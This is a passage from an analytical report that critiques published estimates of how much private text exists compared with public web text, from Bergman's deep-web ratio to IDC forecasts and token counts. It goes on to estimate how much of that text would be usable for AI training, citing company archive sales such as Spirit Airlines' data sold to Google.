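Another common claim is that 80 to 90% of a company's data is unstructured, meaning it doesn't fit into the rows and columns of a database. Unstructured data includes documents and emails, but also photographs, recorded calls, medical scans and security footage, which take up far more space.

The percentage could therefore correspond to almost any amount of text. One company might have 20 terabytes of databases and 80 terabytes of written documents. Another might have the same amount of databases, 79.9 terabytes of video and 0.1 terabytes of documents. Both could correctly report that 80% of their data is unstructured, although the first has 800 times as much text in documents. Free text inside databases, such as a nurse's notes, may not count as unstructured.

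The 80% figure seems to have no measurement behind it. In 1998 the investment bank Merrill Lynch wrote that some estimates ran as high as 80%, without giving a clear source. In *Deconstructing a Content Management Urban Legend*, Mancini, a former president of the information management association AIIM, describes tracing the number as far as a supposed 1998 report by the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand. AIIM had no copy in its archives. Mancini offered a free membership to anyone who could produce one, and nobody did.

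Early versions of the 80% claim did refer to text, but their wording varied. *How much structure do you carry* (Vinson, 2008) quotes the claim from an article by the analyst Seth Grimes: "80% of business-related information resides in unstructured form, primarily text". Grimes argued that a high share was obvious from how much of the working day people spend on emails, reports and conversations. This is a reasonable argument about people's time, but it doesn't show how many bytes the material fills. *Structure, Models and Meaning* (Grimes, 2005) had called the 80% plausible for email, documents, audio and images taken together.

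Two surveys produced lower numbers. TDWI's *Unstructured Data* (2007) reports one of them, in which TDWI's research arm asked people who manage company data to estimate how their organisation's data was divided by type. The average estimates were 47% structured, 31% unstructured and 22% semi-structured, which includes formats such as news feeds that mix text with labelled fields. Even combined, unstructured and semi-structured data make up only 53%. TDWI's Philip Russom admitted that the respondents worked mostly with structured data, which probably lowered their estimates of the unstructured share.

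Mancini later asked 500 senior executives for their best guess, and their answers averaged 63%. His question listed documents, images, conversations, forms and text messages as examples of unstructured information. Neither survey measured stored data, and an executive is unlikely to know how many bytes of video the company stores. But the answers suggest that the 80% figure was a slogan people in the industry repeated, not something they had observed at work.

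IDC sells its own forecast of the split between structured and unstructured data, the *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Structured and Unstructured Data Forecast, 2024–2028*. In the summary, IDC expects both kinds to surge and structured data to grow rapidly, partly because of AI and connected devices. The summary doesn't give the percentages, and they wouldn't show how much of the data is text.

### Sponsors and secret methods

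Companies that sell storage paid for many of the best-known editions. EMC sponsored the earlier ones, and Seagate sponsored those of 2017 and 2018. Bialik (2011) wrote in the Wall Street Journal that EMC's sponsorship didn't influence the results, and quoted Reinsel calling the estimate "an independent analysis".

There is no evidence that Reinsel was wrong, but a sponsor can benefit from the figures without changing them. The 2018 white paper concludes that manufacturers must ship over 22 zettabytes of storage between 2018 and 2025, about 59% of it on hard disks, Seagate's main product. Counting every copy and viewing also suits a storage maker better than counting only original documents. StorageNewsletter noted that the 2020 storage forecast had no sponsor, but technology suppliers are still among IDC's intended customers, since its paid forecasts include a section of advice for them.

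The secrecy of the method is a more serious weakness. IDC charges $7,500 for the 22-page datasphere forecast and the same for the nine-page taxonomy. The free appendix to the white paper explains the steps, but it doesn't list how many devices are in each category, how much data IDC assumes each one creates, or how many times it assumes people copy or view that data. Without these numbers, nobody outside IDC can recalculate the total or test which assumption affects it most.

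Hilbert's review of the eight main families of such inventories compares how fully IDC and López and Hilbert documented their work. For its 2008 edition, IDC published one page on methods and key assumptions, listed 52 sources, and said it had also used internal databases. López and Hilbert published more than 300 pages of assumptions and details, with over 1,100 sources. Hilbert attributes the difference mainly to one study being commercial and the other academic, and stresses that the researchers were also asking different questions.

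That seems fair to IDC, but publishing the details still helps readers test an estimate. Someone who doubts López and Hilbert's assumption about the capacity of a tape, for example, can change it and see how the result changes. The published assumptions may still be wrong. Roger Bohn, who co-wrote the San Diego server study, told Bialik that any such work needs "heroic assumptions" because the data researchers would like will never be available.

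### What the figures are useful for

IDC's totals are useful mainly to people who build or buy equipment. A disk manufacturer needs to know how much capacity customers will want, whatever they store on it. Reinsel and colleagues calculated that shipments over the four years from 2018 to 2021 would have to exceed the 6.9 zettabytes shipped in the previous twenty years. The datasphere can also help a network operator plan for traffic, since a video uses the same capacity every time someone watches it.

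IDC's StorageSphere estimate is probably more reliable than its datasphere estimate. Manufacturers know how many drives they sell and how much each one holds, so the main uncertainties in the StorageSphere are how long drives stay in use and how full they are. The datasphere also requires an estimate of how much data billions of devices generate.

Growth rates can be more reliable than totals, because an error that stays the same from year to year largely cancels out. Hilbert makes this point about inventories in general, but it holds only while the method stays the same, and IDC keeps revising its method. Trends within one edition are therefore safer to use than growth calculated across editions, such as from 281 exabytes in 2007 to 218 zettabytes in 2025.

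The StorageSphere can provide only an upper limit on the amount of stored text, because it includes all stored data. If all 8.9 zettabytes stored in 2024 had been plain text, they would have held about 2.2 billion T tokens. This limit is more than 300,000 times the 6,000T from the direct estimates, so it rules out none of them.

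## Why do estimates of the private-to-public ratio differ so widely?

Researchers who count text in tokens estimate that there is roughly two to ten times as much private text as text on the public web. Other published ratios of closed to open data are about 100, 500, 2,600 and a billion. These larger ratios compare unlike things, such as a year of email files with the pages on the web, or all the world's video with the text that trained one model. Most of the difference between estimates disappears when they compare text with text, and arithmetic errors explain very little of it.

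### The deep web in 2000

The oldest ratio still cited comes from *The Deep Web*, a white paper by Michael Bergman, chairman of the search-software company BrightPlanet. The paper uses data from March 2000 and estimates the deep web at 7,500 terabytes and the surface web, the pages that search engines can reach by following links, at 19 terabytes. The ratio is about 400 by size and 550 by number of documents, so people usually quote it as 500.

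Bergman's figure for the surface web is one billion pages at 18.7 kilobytes each, including layout code but not images. For the deep web, he multiplied the number of searchable databases by their average size.

He estimated the number by comparing directories of such databases. Lycos, a commercial directory, listed 5,081, and Infomine, an academic one, listed 2,969. Both listed 156 of the same sites. If each list were a random sample, the total would be:

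5,081 × 2,969 ÷ 156 ≈ 97,000

Two other pairs of directories gave estimates of 44,000 and 68,000. Bergman preferred the Lycos and Infomine pair because their compilers had different aims. He argued that all these estimates were too low, since directories tend to list the same well-known sites. He used 100,000 in his first version and later raised it to 200,000.

To estimate the average size of a site, Bergman inspected 700 sites at random and managed to measure 100 of them. They averaged 5.43 million records of 13.7 kilobytes each, or 74.4 gigabytes per site. The white paper instead gives the average as 74.4 megabytes, multiplied by 200,000 sites. That comes to only 15 terabytes, which would make the deep web smaller than the surface web. The published total of 7,440 terabytes works only with gigabytes and the original 100,000 sites, and an endnote confirms that Bergman raised the number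 of sites without updating the total.

The misprint doesn't affect the ratio, but the average depends heavily on a few giant databases. The median site had 4,950 records, about 1/1,100 of the mean. Bergman used a survey calculator to choose a sample size of 100, aiming for a 10% margin of error. Such calculators are meant for percentages, not for averages as skewed as this one. One more or one fewer giant database in the sample could have changed the total a great deal.

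The surface figure was also out of date when he used it. Bergman called 2.5 billion pages a more accurate count, which lowers the ratio to about 160. The first edition of the Berkeley inventory, *How Much Information?* from 2000, repeats Bergman's range of 400 to 550, then compares his 7,500 terabytes with a surface web of up to 50 terabytes and gets a ratio of 150.

Even a perfect measurement of this kind wouldn't give the ratio of private to public text. Bergman left out email and company intranets, and he found that 95% of the deep web was open to anyone without a fee or subscription. Much of it wasn't prose. He listed 60 of the largest sites, which held about 750 terabytes in total. Two archives of climate and satellite data, at the US agencies NOAA and NASA, held 78% of that, while Lexis-Nexis, a large paid database of law and news, held less than 2%.

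### How the ratio survived

The journal that republished the white paper introduced it as a marketing tool, though one worth reading, but later writers mostly treated it as a measurement.

The 2003 edition of *How Much Information?*, from Berkeley's School of Information Management and Systems, lists the deep web at 91,850 terabytes, twelve times Bergman's figure. The researchers measured the surface web at 167 terabytes and multiplied it by 550, a ratio from Bergman's study, which they called a "landmark". They didn't measure the deep web again, so its apparent growth came entirely from the surface web figure.

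*A Comparative Study of Hidden Web Crawlers* (2014) still gives the ratio as 500 and the number of documents as nearly 550 billion. It also says the hidden web has up to 2,000 times the content of the surface web, but Bergman's figure of 1,000 to 2,000 was only for "quality content". He got it by multiplying the size ratio by roughly three, because deep sites had returned a higher share of relevant results in five test searches. *Information Operations Recognition* (2019) includes both the claim that the deep web has 500 times as many documents and an estimate that it has only twice as much information as the rest of the web.

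The ratio has since appeared in writing about AI. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the private web as two orders of magnitude, or about 100 times, larger than the public surface web, and cites two references for this. Ari Juels, one of the survey's editors, had earlier co-written *Props for Machine-Learning Security* (Juels and Koushanfar, 2024), which gives the same figure for the deep web and cites two sources for it, one of which is Bergman's paper. The 2026 figure therefore probably rests, at least in part, on 100 websites that Bergman measured in March 2000.

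The ratio also came to mean something different. Allen and colleagues give email, health data and financial records as examples of the private web. Bergman excluded email and counted databases that were almost all public, so his data can't show how much email or how many health records exist.

### A year of email in 2002

The SIMS researchers' own estimate for email gives a much larger ratio. They put the original email of 2002 at 440,606 terabytes, about 2,600 times their estimate of 167 terabytes for the surface web.

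They started from 31 billion emails a day at 59 kilobytes each, or 667,585 terabytes a year, and removed about a third as spam. (In one place they give the yearly total as 3.35 petabytes, which is about 200 times too low.) For the web, they downloaded 9,806 sites, found 33.1 gigabytes of files, and scaled this up to 42.8 million web servers. Exact scaling gives about 144 terabytes. They seem to have got a slightly higher number by rounding the sample to 0.02% of all servers.

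The size of an email matters far more. Fifty words of plain text take up about 275 bytes, so a 59-kilobyte email with 50 words in it is more than 200 times as large as its text. The rest is presumably attachments, formatting and quoted messages. In the same table, the researchers counted instant messages as text only, at 150 bytes each. As a result, email appears to be 1,600 times as large as instant messaging, although people sent only about four times as many non-spam emails as instant messages.

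The ratio can be recalculated as text, using 50 words per email and assuming that 40% of the bytes on the web were text:

- Emails a year, without spam: 31 billion × 365 × 0.66 ≈ 7.5 trillion
- Text in those emails: 7.5 trillion × 275 bytes ≈ 2,050 terabytes
- Text on the surface web: 167 terabytes × 0.4 ≈ 67 terabytes
- Ratio: 2,050 ÷ 67 ≈ 31

The 40% comes from a 1999 study in Nature, which found that the average page shrank from 18.7 to 7.3 kilobytes once layout code and white space were removed. That study didn't count images, while the 167 terabytes includes images, sound and video. If only a tenth of the web's bytes were text, the ratio would be about 120. The ratio would also triple if the mean length of an email were 153 words, as in the Yahoo study of replies.

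Other corrections lower the ratio. Even without spam, email includes other mass mail and duplicates. If only 10% of all emails were original, as Villalobos and colleagues assume for recent years, the ratio would be about 5. A few dozen is therefore a reasonable estimate from the 2003 table, though the true ratio could be much lower or higher.

Even then, the comparison is between a year of email and everything on the web. The first edition of *How Much Information?* allows a comparison between stored email and the web. One email provider used 27 terabytes for 14.5 million mailboxes, which suggests a little over 900 terabytes for the world's 500 million mailboxes. The report concluded that people kept only about one message in 17. At the report's average of 18.5 kilobytes per message, 900 terabytes is about 50 billion messages, or 14 terabytes of text at 50 words each. That is within the report's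 estimate of 10 to 20 terabytes for text on the surface web.

In 2000, when the average mailbox was less than 2 megabytes, the world's stored email and public web pages held about the same amount of text. People keep far more mail today, so this result doesn't apply to the present, but it shows how much of the 2,600 figure came from attachments and from counting mail that people soon deleted.

### Counting both sides in tokens

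Token-based ratios are small because they leave out attachments, layout and video. The total of 3,000T tokens from Villalobos and colleagues consists of 2,000T of private text and 1,000T from the indexed web, a ratio of 2 to 1.

The 2,000T of private text is about 4 times the median estimate of 510T for the indexed web. Adding 3,100T for five years of email brings private text to 5,100T and the ratio to 10. The email and chat totals from the blog Educating Silicon add up to 1,850T, or 3.6 times the indexed web.

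The ratio still depends on which public text is counted. Dividing 5,100T of private text by the 130T in Common Crawl gives 39. Dividing it by 100T of distinct usable web text gives 51, but then only the public text has been filtered. These differences are much easier to deal with than those in the older ratios, because readers can see which text is being compared and substitute other estimates.

### 180 zettabytes and a training set

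The largest ratio comes from an essay written to influence American research policy. In *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), Trask and Strahm argue that AI developers lack access to data, rather than that data is scarce. They write that the world has digitised 180 to 200 zettabytes of data, while the largest training sets are a few hundred terabytes. They summarise the world's data as over a million times larger than the data used to train today's leading models.

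The essay's figure of "over a million" is true but understates the ratio from its own inputs by a factor of a thousand. The largest training set in its table, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, is 180 terabytes, and 180 zettabytes is a billion times that. The essay later gives the billion figure, and it uses a million for a comparison with the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages and other media.

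The more serious problem is that Trask and Strahm treat the 180 zettabytes as a store of private data that a better system could give access to, when most of it is probably never kept. The figure is very close to IDC's 2021 forecast of 181 zettabytes for 2025, and probably derives from it. IDC's total covers data produced in a year in every medium, and people keep only about 2% of it. The total also includes broadcasts and films that anyone can watch.

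The other side of the ratio is 180 terabytes of text, calculated from 30 trillion tokens at 6 bytes per token. Llama 4's training data also included images, so this figure isn't the size of the material Meta collected.

The table below changes one part of the comparison at a time. It uses the 8.9 zettabytes that IDC expected for 2024 as stored data, and the 5,100T from the token counts as private text.

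| Comparison | Larger side | Smaller side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the essay | 180 ZB, all data in a year | 180 TB, one training set | 1 billion |
| Only data in storage | 8.9 ZB | 180 TB | 50 million |
| Only private text | 20 PB | 180 TB | 110 |
| Indexed web in place of the training set | 20 PB | 2 PB | 10 |

Counting only text lowers the ratio by a factor of more than 400,000, compared with 20 for counting only stored data and 11 for using the whole indexed web. The 2,000T that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for closed platforms and messages takes up about 8 petabytes, slightly more than the average amount of data per second in IDC's count for 2025.

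OpenMined, a non-profit that promotes the same approach to private data, published a different version of the claim in *No, AI hasn't run out of data*. It estimates that AI has so far used less than 0.01% of all data, and that the remaining 99.99% is more than 180 zettabytes. Taken literally, the ratio of unused to used data is at least 10,000. But 0.01% of 180 zettabytes is 18 exabytes, or 100,000 times the largest training set in Trask and Strahm's table. OpenMined also counts data used for testing and running models, which could add something to the amount used, but it gives no calculation.

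A smaller ratio has the same weakness. *Web Archive Analytics* (2021) puts all textual web pages at well under 1 exabyte and the deep web at up to 200 exabytes, a ratio of more than 200. The 200 exabytes, which the paper calls an "educated guess", include paid films and music, video calls and online games, as well as email and cloud storage. If they included all 5,100T of private text, that text would be about 0.01% of the bytes.

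### Is a fifth of stored data text?

Direct counts could miss a lot of text, so estimates based on storage are a useful check. In *What Is the Content of the World's Technologically Mediated Information*, Hilbert (2014) divided the world's information into text, images, audio and video, and found that text took up 20% of storage in 2007, up from about 0.25% in 1986. Text also made up 27% of traffic on the fixed-line internet.

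If a fifth of the 8.9 zettabytes in storage were plain text, that would be about 445 million T tokens, nearly 90,000 times the 5,100T from the direct counts. No plausible error in the number of emails or messages could explain a gap that large.

The difference comes mostly from the definition of text. Hilbert counts all letters and digits, including those in databases of bank transactions and scientific measurements. His total for 2007 was about 60 exabytes, or 9 gigabytes for each of the 6.7 billion people then alive. If all of that were writing, it would be at least 1.6 billion words per person, which would take about 4,500 years to write at 1,000 words a day. The number of words would be even higher because Hilbert's figures are for compressed data. Nearly all of this text must have been numbers, codes, other machine output or copies. By his count, all the world's printed books, newspapers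 and paper advertising, including every copy, came to about 19 petabytes, or 1/3,000 of the digital total.

The 20% is also an inference. Statistics on the contents of disks were scarce, so Hilbert used internet traffic as a stand-in:

1. Equipment at internet exchange points records how much traffic belongs to email, web pages, file sharing, streaming and so on.
2. Other studies give the typical mix of text, images, audio and video in each of these.
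3. Hilbert assumed that the disks in personal computers had the average of the mixes for web pages and file sharing, and that server disks had the mix for web pages. He made similar assumptions for digital tape, data CDs and flash drives.

He calls this "obviously questionable" and gives "brutal practicality" as the main reason, since the traffic data were much better. He also argues that people store what they download, which is reasonable for shared music and films on a home computer in 2007. The argument is less convincing for a company's servers, because one stored copy of a popular video may be sent a million times and a sales database may never be sent outside the company.

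Computer disks, server disks and digital tape made up 61% of the world's storage capacity in 2007, and DVDs, which hold mainly video, made up another 21%. For text to reach 20% of the total, about a third of the contents of the disks and tape had to be text. Hilbert mostly inferred those contents from traffic, so most of the 20% estimate depends on that inference.

He also measured storage capacity, including unused space, and converted everything to the best compression available in 2007. Compression can shrink text by a factor of up to 7 and video by up to 60. His shares therefore differ from the shares of actual disk space, and whether they are higher or lower depends on how people had stored their files.

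The percentages are old as well. Film streaming had barely begun in 2007, and its growth has probably reduced text's share since then. The 20% figure also doesn't fit IDC's datasphere, which includes broadcasting. When Hilbert combined storage with broadcasting and telecommunications, text fell to 3.5% of the total and video rose to 89%.

His study therefore indicates that letters and digits took up a substantial part of storage in 2007, perhaps a fifth, but it can't show how much of that was writing.

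### The case for access without the ratio

Trask and Strahm have a better argument that doesn't depend on zettabyte estimates. They point out that models can learn from much more than text, including health records, financial transactions, readings from industrial sensors, unpublished research data and supply-chain records. Organisations use such data to make decisions, so they have a reason to keep it accurate. Very little of it is on the public web, and more web text would not replace it.

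One explanation for the shortage of accessible data is that owners lose control of data when they share or sell it. A hospital that gives a developer its records can't control how they are then copied and used. If it sells them, every buyer can become a rival seller. Most owners therefore keep their data, and developers run out while useful data remains in storage.

They propose "attribution-based control", which would let data owners decide which of a model's predictions their data may support, and let users decide which sources to rely on. Owners could then charge each time their data contributed to an answer. OpenMined makes a similar case for medicine, where the relevant data is split among hospitals, insurers, research collections and patients.

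This argument seems right about the importance of access, at least for specialised models. A collection of scans with confirmed diagnoses could easily improve a diagnostic model more than another trillion tokens of web pages. But the collection's value depends on what the scans show, and its size in bytes is a poor guide to that. A sensor that records the same temperature every second for a year produces a lot of data with almost nothing to learn from it. The claim about accuracy also needs evidence, because a company presumably checks the fields it uses for billing more carefully than the rest.

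Trask and Strahm's own reasoning about computing power counts against using the full ratio. They argue that developers aren't secretly training on 10 to 100 times more data because that would take 10 to 100 times more computing. By the same reasoning, training on a million times more data would take about a million times more computing, so developers could use only a tiny selection of the world's data even if they had access to all of it. The claim worth testing is Trask and Strahm's more modest one, that a small fraction of this data would be extremely valuable.

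### The published ratios side by side

| Source | Closed side | Open side | Published ratio | With text on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrightPlanet | 7,500 TB of searchable databases, 95% public | 19 TB of web pages | 400–550 | Unknown |
| SIMS | 440,606 TB of email files in a year | 167 TB of web files | 2,600, from its table | About 30, or 5 if 10% of email is original |
| *Web Archive Analytics* | Up to 200 EB, including films and games | Under 1 EB of web pages | Over 200 | Unknown |
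| Villalobos and colleagues | 2,000T tokens of posts and messages | 1,000T tokens on the indexed web | 2 | 4 with the median for the web, 10 with email added |
| Trask and Strahm | 180 ZB of all data | 180 TB of training text | Over a million, or a billion | 110, or 10 against the indexed web |
| OpenMined | More than 99.99% of all data | Less than 0.01% | Over 10,000 | Same 180 ZB as above |
| Allen and colleagues | The private web, no size given | The surface web, no size given | About 100 | Unknown |

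Two of the rows use the same count of private text, so the agreement near 10 in the last column isn't independent evidence. The 2003 table is the only other source that allows a comparison of text with text, and it describes a time when people kept little of their mail.

The choice between these ratios affects forecasts of when developers will run out of text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that adding 2,000T of private text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because training sets have been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a stock ten times as large would last about two and a half years longer, one a million times as large about 16 years longer, and one a billion times as large about 24 years longer.

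## How much private text would be usable for training?

There is probably more good private text than distinct usable text on the public web (about 100T tokens), but developers can reach very little of the private text. Most private text in storage is copies and automated email. Some of the rest makes no sense to an outsider, and almost all of it belongs to people and organisations that haven't agreed to share it.

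### Copies and quoted threads

According to EnronData's *Deduplication and Attachment Stripping*, even an email to one person typically ends up in at least three places: the sender's sent folder, the sender's inbox and the recipient's inbox. Keeping only one of three copies would remove two-thirds of the text.

The Enron emails allow a rough measurement of how much private text would be usable. The standard archive of about 150 mailboxes contains about 810 million characters. UC San Diego's *The EnronSent Corpus* describes a cleaned collection of 96,107 messages from the users' sent folders, totaling 13.8 million words. At 5.5 characters per word, the collection contains about 76 million characters, or 9% of the archive.

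Each message has only one sender, so looking only at sent mail counts each message once. If these 150 mailboxes were typical of a whole company, about 9% of its stored email text would be original writing by its own staff. The true share could be higher, because the cleaned collection covers only part of the archive and leaves out original mail from outside the company. It could be lower if some quoted text survived the cleaning.

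The cleaned messages average 144 words, close to the average of 153 for Yahoo Mail replies and almost three times the 50 words per message used in both published estimates of the world's email.

Deleting every quotation would also lose some original text. In the Enron archive, many emails survive only as quotations in later messages, because someone deleted the original or never received it. A careful developer would check that the archive contains the original before removing a quotation.

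Lawyers who review a company's email for a lawsuit also group near-copies together, which makes the review faster and more consistent. But the amount of duplication depends on whose mailboxes the case covers, and there seems to be no representative rate for these collections.

### Automatic messages and old files

The Yahoo studies showed that software generates most consumer email. No comparable study has measured the share for work email, but office systems also produce alerts, calendar notices and logs. A model can learn the form of a standard alert from a few examples, so training on another hundred thousand adds almost nothing.

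Companies also keep a lot of data that nobody uses, often called dark data. Quartz reports that one of the world's largest PC makers collected usage data for seven years without looking at it. When The Modern Data Company analysed the data, it found that two of the 70 fields had been wrong the whole time. The firm sells help with organising such data, and a single case doesn't show how common the problem is. Many surveys of dark data also come from firms that sell storage or clean-up tools. These surveys generally ask managers to estimate a percentage, which is weak evidence about how much text is worthless.

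A file that is useless to its owner may still be useful for training. An old price list is probably useless for training too, but a 2015 repair report can still show how an engineer found the fault. Age alone is therefore a poor reason to discard a document. There is a better reason to discard old versions of the same document, because most of their text is repeated.

### Short messages and missing context

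Many private messages are very short, but dropping short emails would lose little text. The lengths from the Yahoo study imply that replies of up to 100 words contain at most 27% of the text.

Chat messages average about six words, so a filter applied to each message separately would discard nearly all of them. A developer could instead combine the messages in a conversation into one document. A hundred messages would make about 600 words, the length of a short article.

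Missing context is harder to fix. "Fine, do it the same way as last time" is clear to a colleague, but an outsider doesn't know what "it" is or what happened last time. The answer may be in a phone call, a spreadsheet or another employee's mailbox. Removing names to protect privacy can make this worse, since the reader may no longer know who asked for something and who did it.

No study seems to have measured what share of private text a stranger could understand. The share is presumably high for reports and manuals, lower for email and lowest for chat.

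### Why a larger stock buys little time

Villalobos and colleagues argue that private text would help developers much less than its size suggests, partly because tripling the stock of text from 1,000 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half.

The delay is short because demand grows by multiplication. Suppose a training run uses the entire 1,000T this year. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, next year's run needs 2,400T and the one after that needs 5,760T. A stock of 3,000T would therefore last only a few months into the second year. The general formula is:

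delay in years = log(new stock ÷ old stock) ÷ log(yearly growth in demand)

For a threefold increase, this gives a delay of 1.25 years. If the indexed web is 510T, the median estimate, instead of 1,000T, the increase is almost fivefold and the delay is 1.8 years. The published figure of 1.5 years is between the two.

This result assumes that training sets keep growing rapidly. If they grew by only 30% a year, tripling the amount of text would delay its exhaustion by more than four years. Most of the disclosed training sets from 2025 are below the 2.4-fold trend, so the delay could be longer than Villalobos and colleagues calculated.

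They also argue that developers couldn't use the whole stock. People wrote their posts and messages without expecting anyone to train models on them, so using them would be "a grave violation" of privacy and would probably lead to lawsuits. Social media posts are also probably much lower in quality than web pages. Finally, the data is split among competing companies, so no single training run is likely to include all of it.

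The privacy and ownership problems are well established, but the claim about quality is a judgement. Villalobos and colleagues cite no experiment comparing models trained on posts or messages with models trained on web pages, and they acknowledge that the quality of instant messages is not well documented. Their argument is also mainly about personal text. A company can sell its own documents without asking millions of users, although its employees may object.

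One way around scattered ownership is to ask people for their own data. Quartz, writing about Vana, a company that helps people contribute their data to AI training, calculates that 100 million people could supply 450T tokens by exporting their data from five platforms each. All of them would have to agree, and each would have to supply 4.5 million tokens, which would take about ten years to write at 1,000 words a day. Much of the text would have to be things they didn't write, such as messages they received or the labels that Instagram assigns to its users.

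### What buyers see in work records

AI developers have started paying for company archives, which suggests that some of this text is worth more than its volume implies. The main argument for its value is that work records show people doing tasks, whereas a web page usually shows only the result. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), an article from the Chinese news agency 财联社, gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. A ticket records the problem, engineers discuss the cause in a chat, an email contains the solution, and the code archive shows the change that fixed it. Together these records show how the problem was solved, which could help train an AI agent to do office work.

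Keeping the records together also supplies missing context. A chat might be unintelligible without the ticket that describes the issue being discussed. The records are therefore worth much more together than separately, and a developer who buys only the email may get little from it.

Deduplication can also remove what makes work records valuable. Ten drafts of a contract are nearly identical, and a deduplication filter designed for web pages would keep only one. But the differences between the drafts show what each side asked for and how the lawyers responded. The same is true of a program's history, where each saved version differs from the last by a few lines.

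The buyers may use the text outside the general training mix. Surge AI, a data supplier, buys archives to build simulated workplaces where agents practise tasks, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). Nick Heiner, who leads that work, said that one company's history on Slack, a workplace chat program, can be worth more than another company's chat, email and calendars combined if its conversations are varied and deep enough. For this use, a few good archives may be worth more than many ordinary ones, and token counts are a poor measure of their value.

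But according to the same account, no company has released tests that compare training on real work records with the alternatives. Developers may have private results that justify the prices, or they may be buying the records in case they turn out to be useful.

### Prices for company archives

The largest data sale with a published inventory is that of Spirit Airlines, an American carrier that shut down in May 2026. Google won the bankruptcy auction in August with a $10 million bid. A Google spokesperson said the data could help improve its products and AI models (Bomey, 2026, *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*). A judge approved the sale on 17 November (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*).

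Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, was the backup bidder at $7.5 million. It had also offered $10 million if it could remove the personal information with its own tools, according to Airways.

Smaller companies have received lower offers. Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the chats, code, files and meeting transcripts of Warmly, a startup that was about to be sold, but its founder declined. Keelan Miskell, who closed a cryptocurrency startup, received about $25,000 for its code and expected around $15,000 more for its workplace documents and chats. SimpleClosure, which arranged Miskell's sale, has handled more than 150 such deals and expects to return over $10 million to startups by the end of 2026.

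Brokers also approach companies that are still operating. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) describes brokers mentioning one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million in their pitches. The brokers also cite more than $45 billion in spending on private data by AI developers, but they benefit from making the market look large. A firmer figure comes from Protege, which helps companies sell their data. It handled deals worth at least $100 million in the first seven or eight months of 2026, compared with about $30 million in the same period of 2025, 财联社 reports.

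### What one airline's archive contains

The Spirit sale provides a rare count of what a large company stores. PPC Land (2026) lists the contents from the schedule attached to the sale agreement. The table converts the parts that contain text into tokens, using assumed lengths: the Enron average for an email, one page for a file, six words for a chat message, ten tokens for a line of code and 100 words for a ticket.

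| Part of the archive | Number | Tokens each | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails since 2018 | 100 million | 470 | 47 billion |
| SharePoint and OneDrive items | 37.7 million | 625 | 24 billion |
| Teams records | 500 million | 7.5 | 3.8 billion |
| Lines of code | about 30 million | 10 | 0.3 billion |
| IT tickets | 670,000 | 125 | 0.08 billion |
| **Total** | | | **75 billion** |

The 75 billion tokens, including copies, are about 0.2% of the 36 trillion in Qwen3's training set. A developer would need the archives of nearly 500 such airlines to match that set, even if it discarded nothing. The price is about $130 per million tokens, but Google was also buying a lot of non-prose data, including 7.5 billion transaction records and 7.3 billion observations of competitors' fares.

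The number of emails is uncertain. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) reports that a court filing released in November raised the email count from 100 million to about 1.9 billion, and the number of SharePoint and OneDrive files to 91 million. Smalley's report on the judge's approval, published three days later, still gives an estimate of 100 million.

The larger number, 1.9 billion emails since 2018, fits better with Spirit's 80,000 email accounts. It works out to about eight emails a day per account, while 100 million would be only 1,250 per account over the whole period, or less than one every two days. The first number, 100 million, may have left out copies, which would mean that about one in nineteen stored emails is distinct. Or Spirit may have corrected a bad estimate.

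With the November numbers, the archive would contain about 1T tokens, or about 3% of Qwen3's training set. If most of the additional emails are copies, the amount of original text would hardly change.

### What a seller has to leave out

Even a bankrupt company can't sell all its data. Spirit's sale excludes 15.8 million customer chat sessions and 30.9 million recorded calls, according to PPC Land. These probably include some of the best examples of employees solving problems, but they also contain customers' personal details. Google also agreed to exclude employees' medical, safety and disciplinary records after the flight attendants' union objected.

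A third party must remove personal information from the remaining data before Google receives it. The contract requires this process to preserve the links between records, so that a ticket, for example, still points to the right person's email after a code has replaced the name. These links make the data useful for training, but they also make it easier to identify people. A group of 121 members of Congress has warned that removing names and addresses doesn't necessarily make data anonymous (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*).

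Wilkins (2026) reports in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* that a bill in Washington state would prohibit employers from selling work records, even de-identified ones. If other states passed similar laws, much of the U.S. market for these records could disappear.

### From gross to usable tokens

Combining the losses gives a rough estimate, although several of the inputs are guesses. If people kept five years of all the email they received, at 50 words per message, their mailboxes would contain about 41,000T tokens. Chat, closed platforms and other office text would add perhaps 3,000T before removing copies and reused passages, for a gross total of about 44,000T. The email figure is probably too high because people delete a lot of automatic mail, but it leaves out quoted text.

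Removing copies, mass mail and automatic messages leaves about 3,500T of original text. The estimates in the table also exclude low-quality text, including text that is too short or unclear without its context. Each cell gives a low, middle and high value.

| Kind of text | Original text | Share good enough for training | Usable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 1,200 / 2,100 / 6,300T | 10 / 20 / 40% | 120 / 420 / 2,500T |
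| Office text other than email | 40 / 250 / 900T | 10 / 20 / 40% | 4 / 50 / 360T |
| Consumer chat | 650 / 1,000 / 1,550T | 1 / 5 / 20% | 7 / 50 / 310T |
| Closed social platforms | 100 / 150 / 200T | 1 / 5 / 20% | 1 / 8 / 40T |
| **Total** | **2,000 / 3,500 / 9,000T** | | **130 / 530 / 3,200T** |

The inputs have different degrees of support:

- For email, the low value assumes that 3% of messages are original, and the high value assumes a mean length of 153 words.
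- The values for other office text are half of the total for office writing, on the assumption that the other half is email.
- The 10 to 40% is Epoch AI's range for deduplicated web text. Applying it to email and office documents is an assumption, since no published experiment supports it.
- The 1 to 20% for chat and social posts is a guess. It is lower because these are shorter and depend more on context.

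The middle estimate of 530T is about five times the distinct usable text on the web. Most of it is email, so the estimate depends heavily on whether email is as useful as an average web page. If only 5% of email were good enough, the total would fall to about 210T.

These amounts assume that developers could use any text they wanted. The share they could obtain legally and with the owners' consent is the least certain input. If it were 1%, which is also a guess, they would get about 5T tokens.

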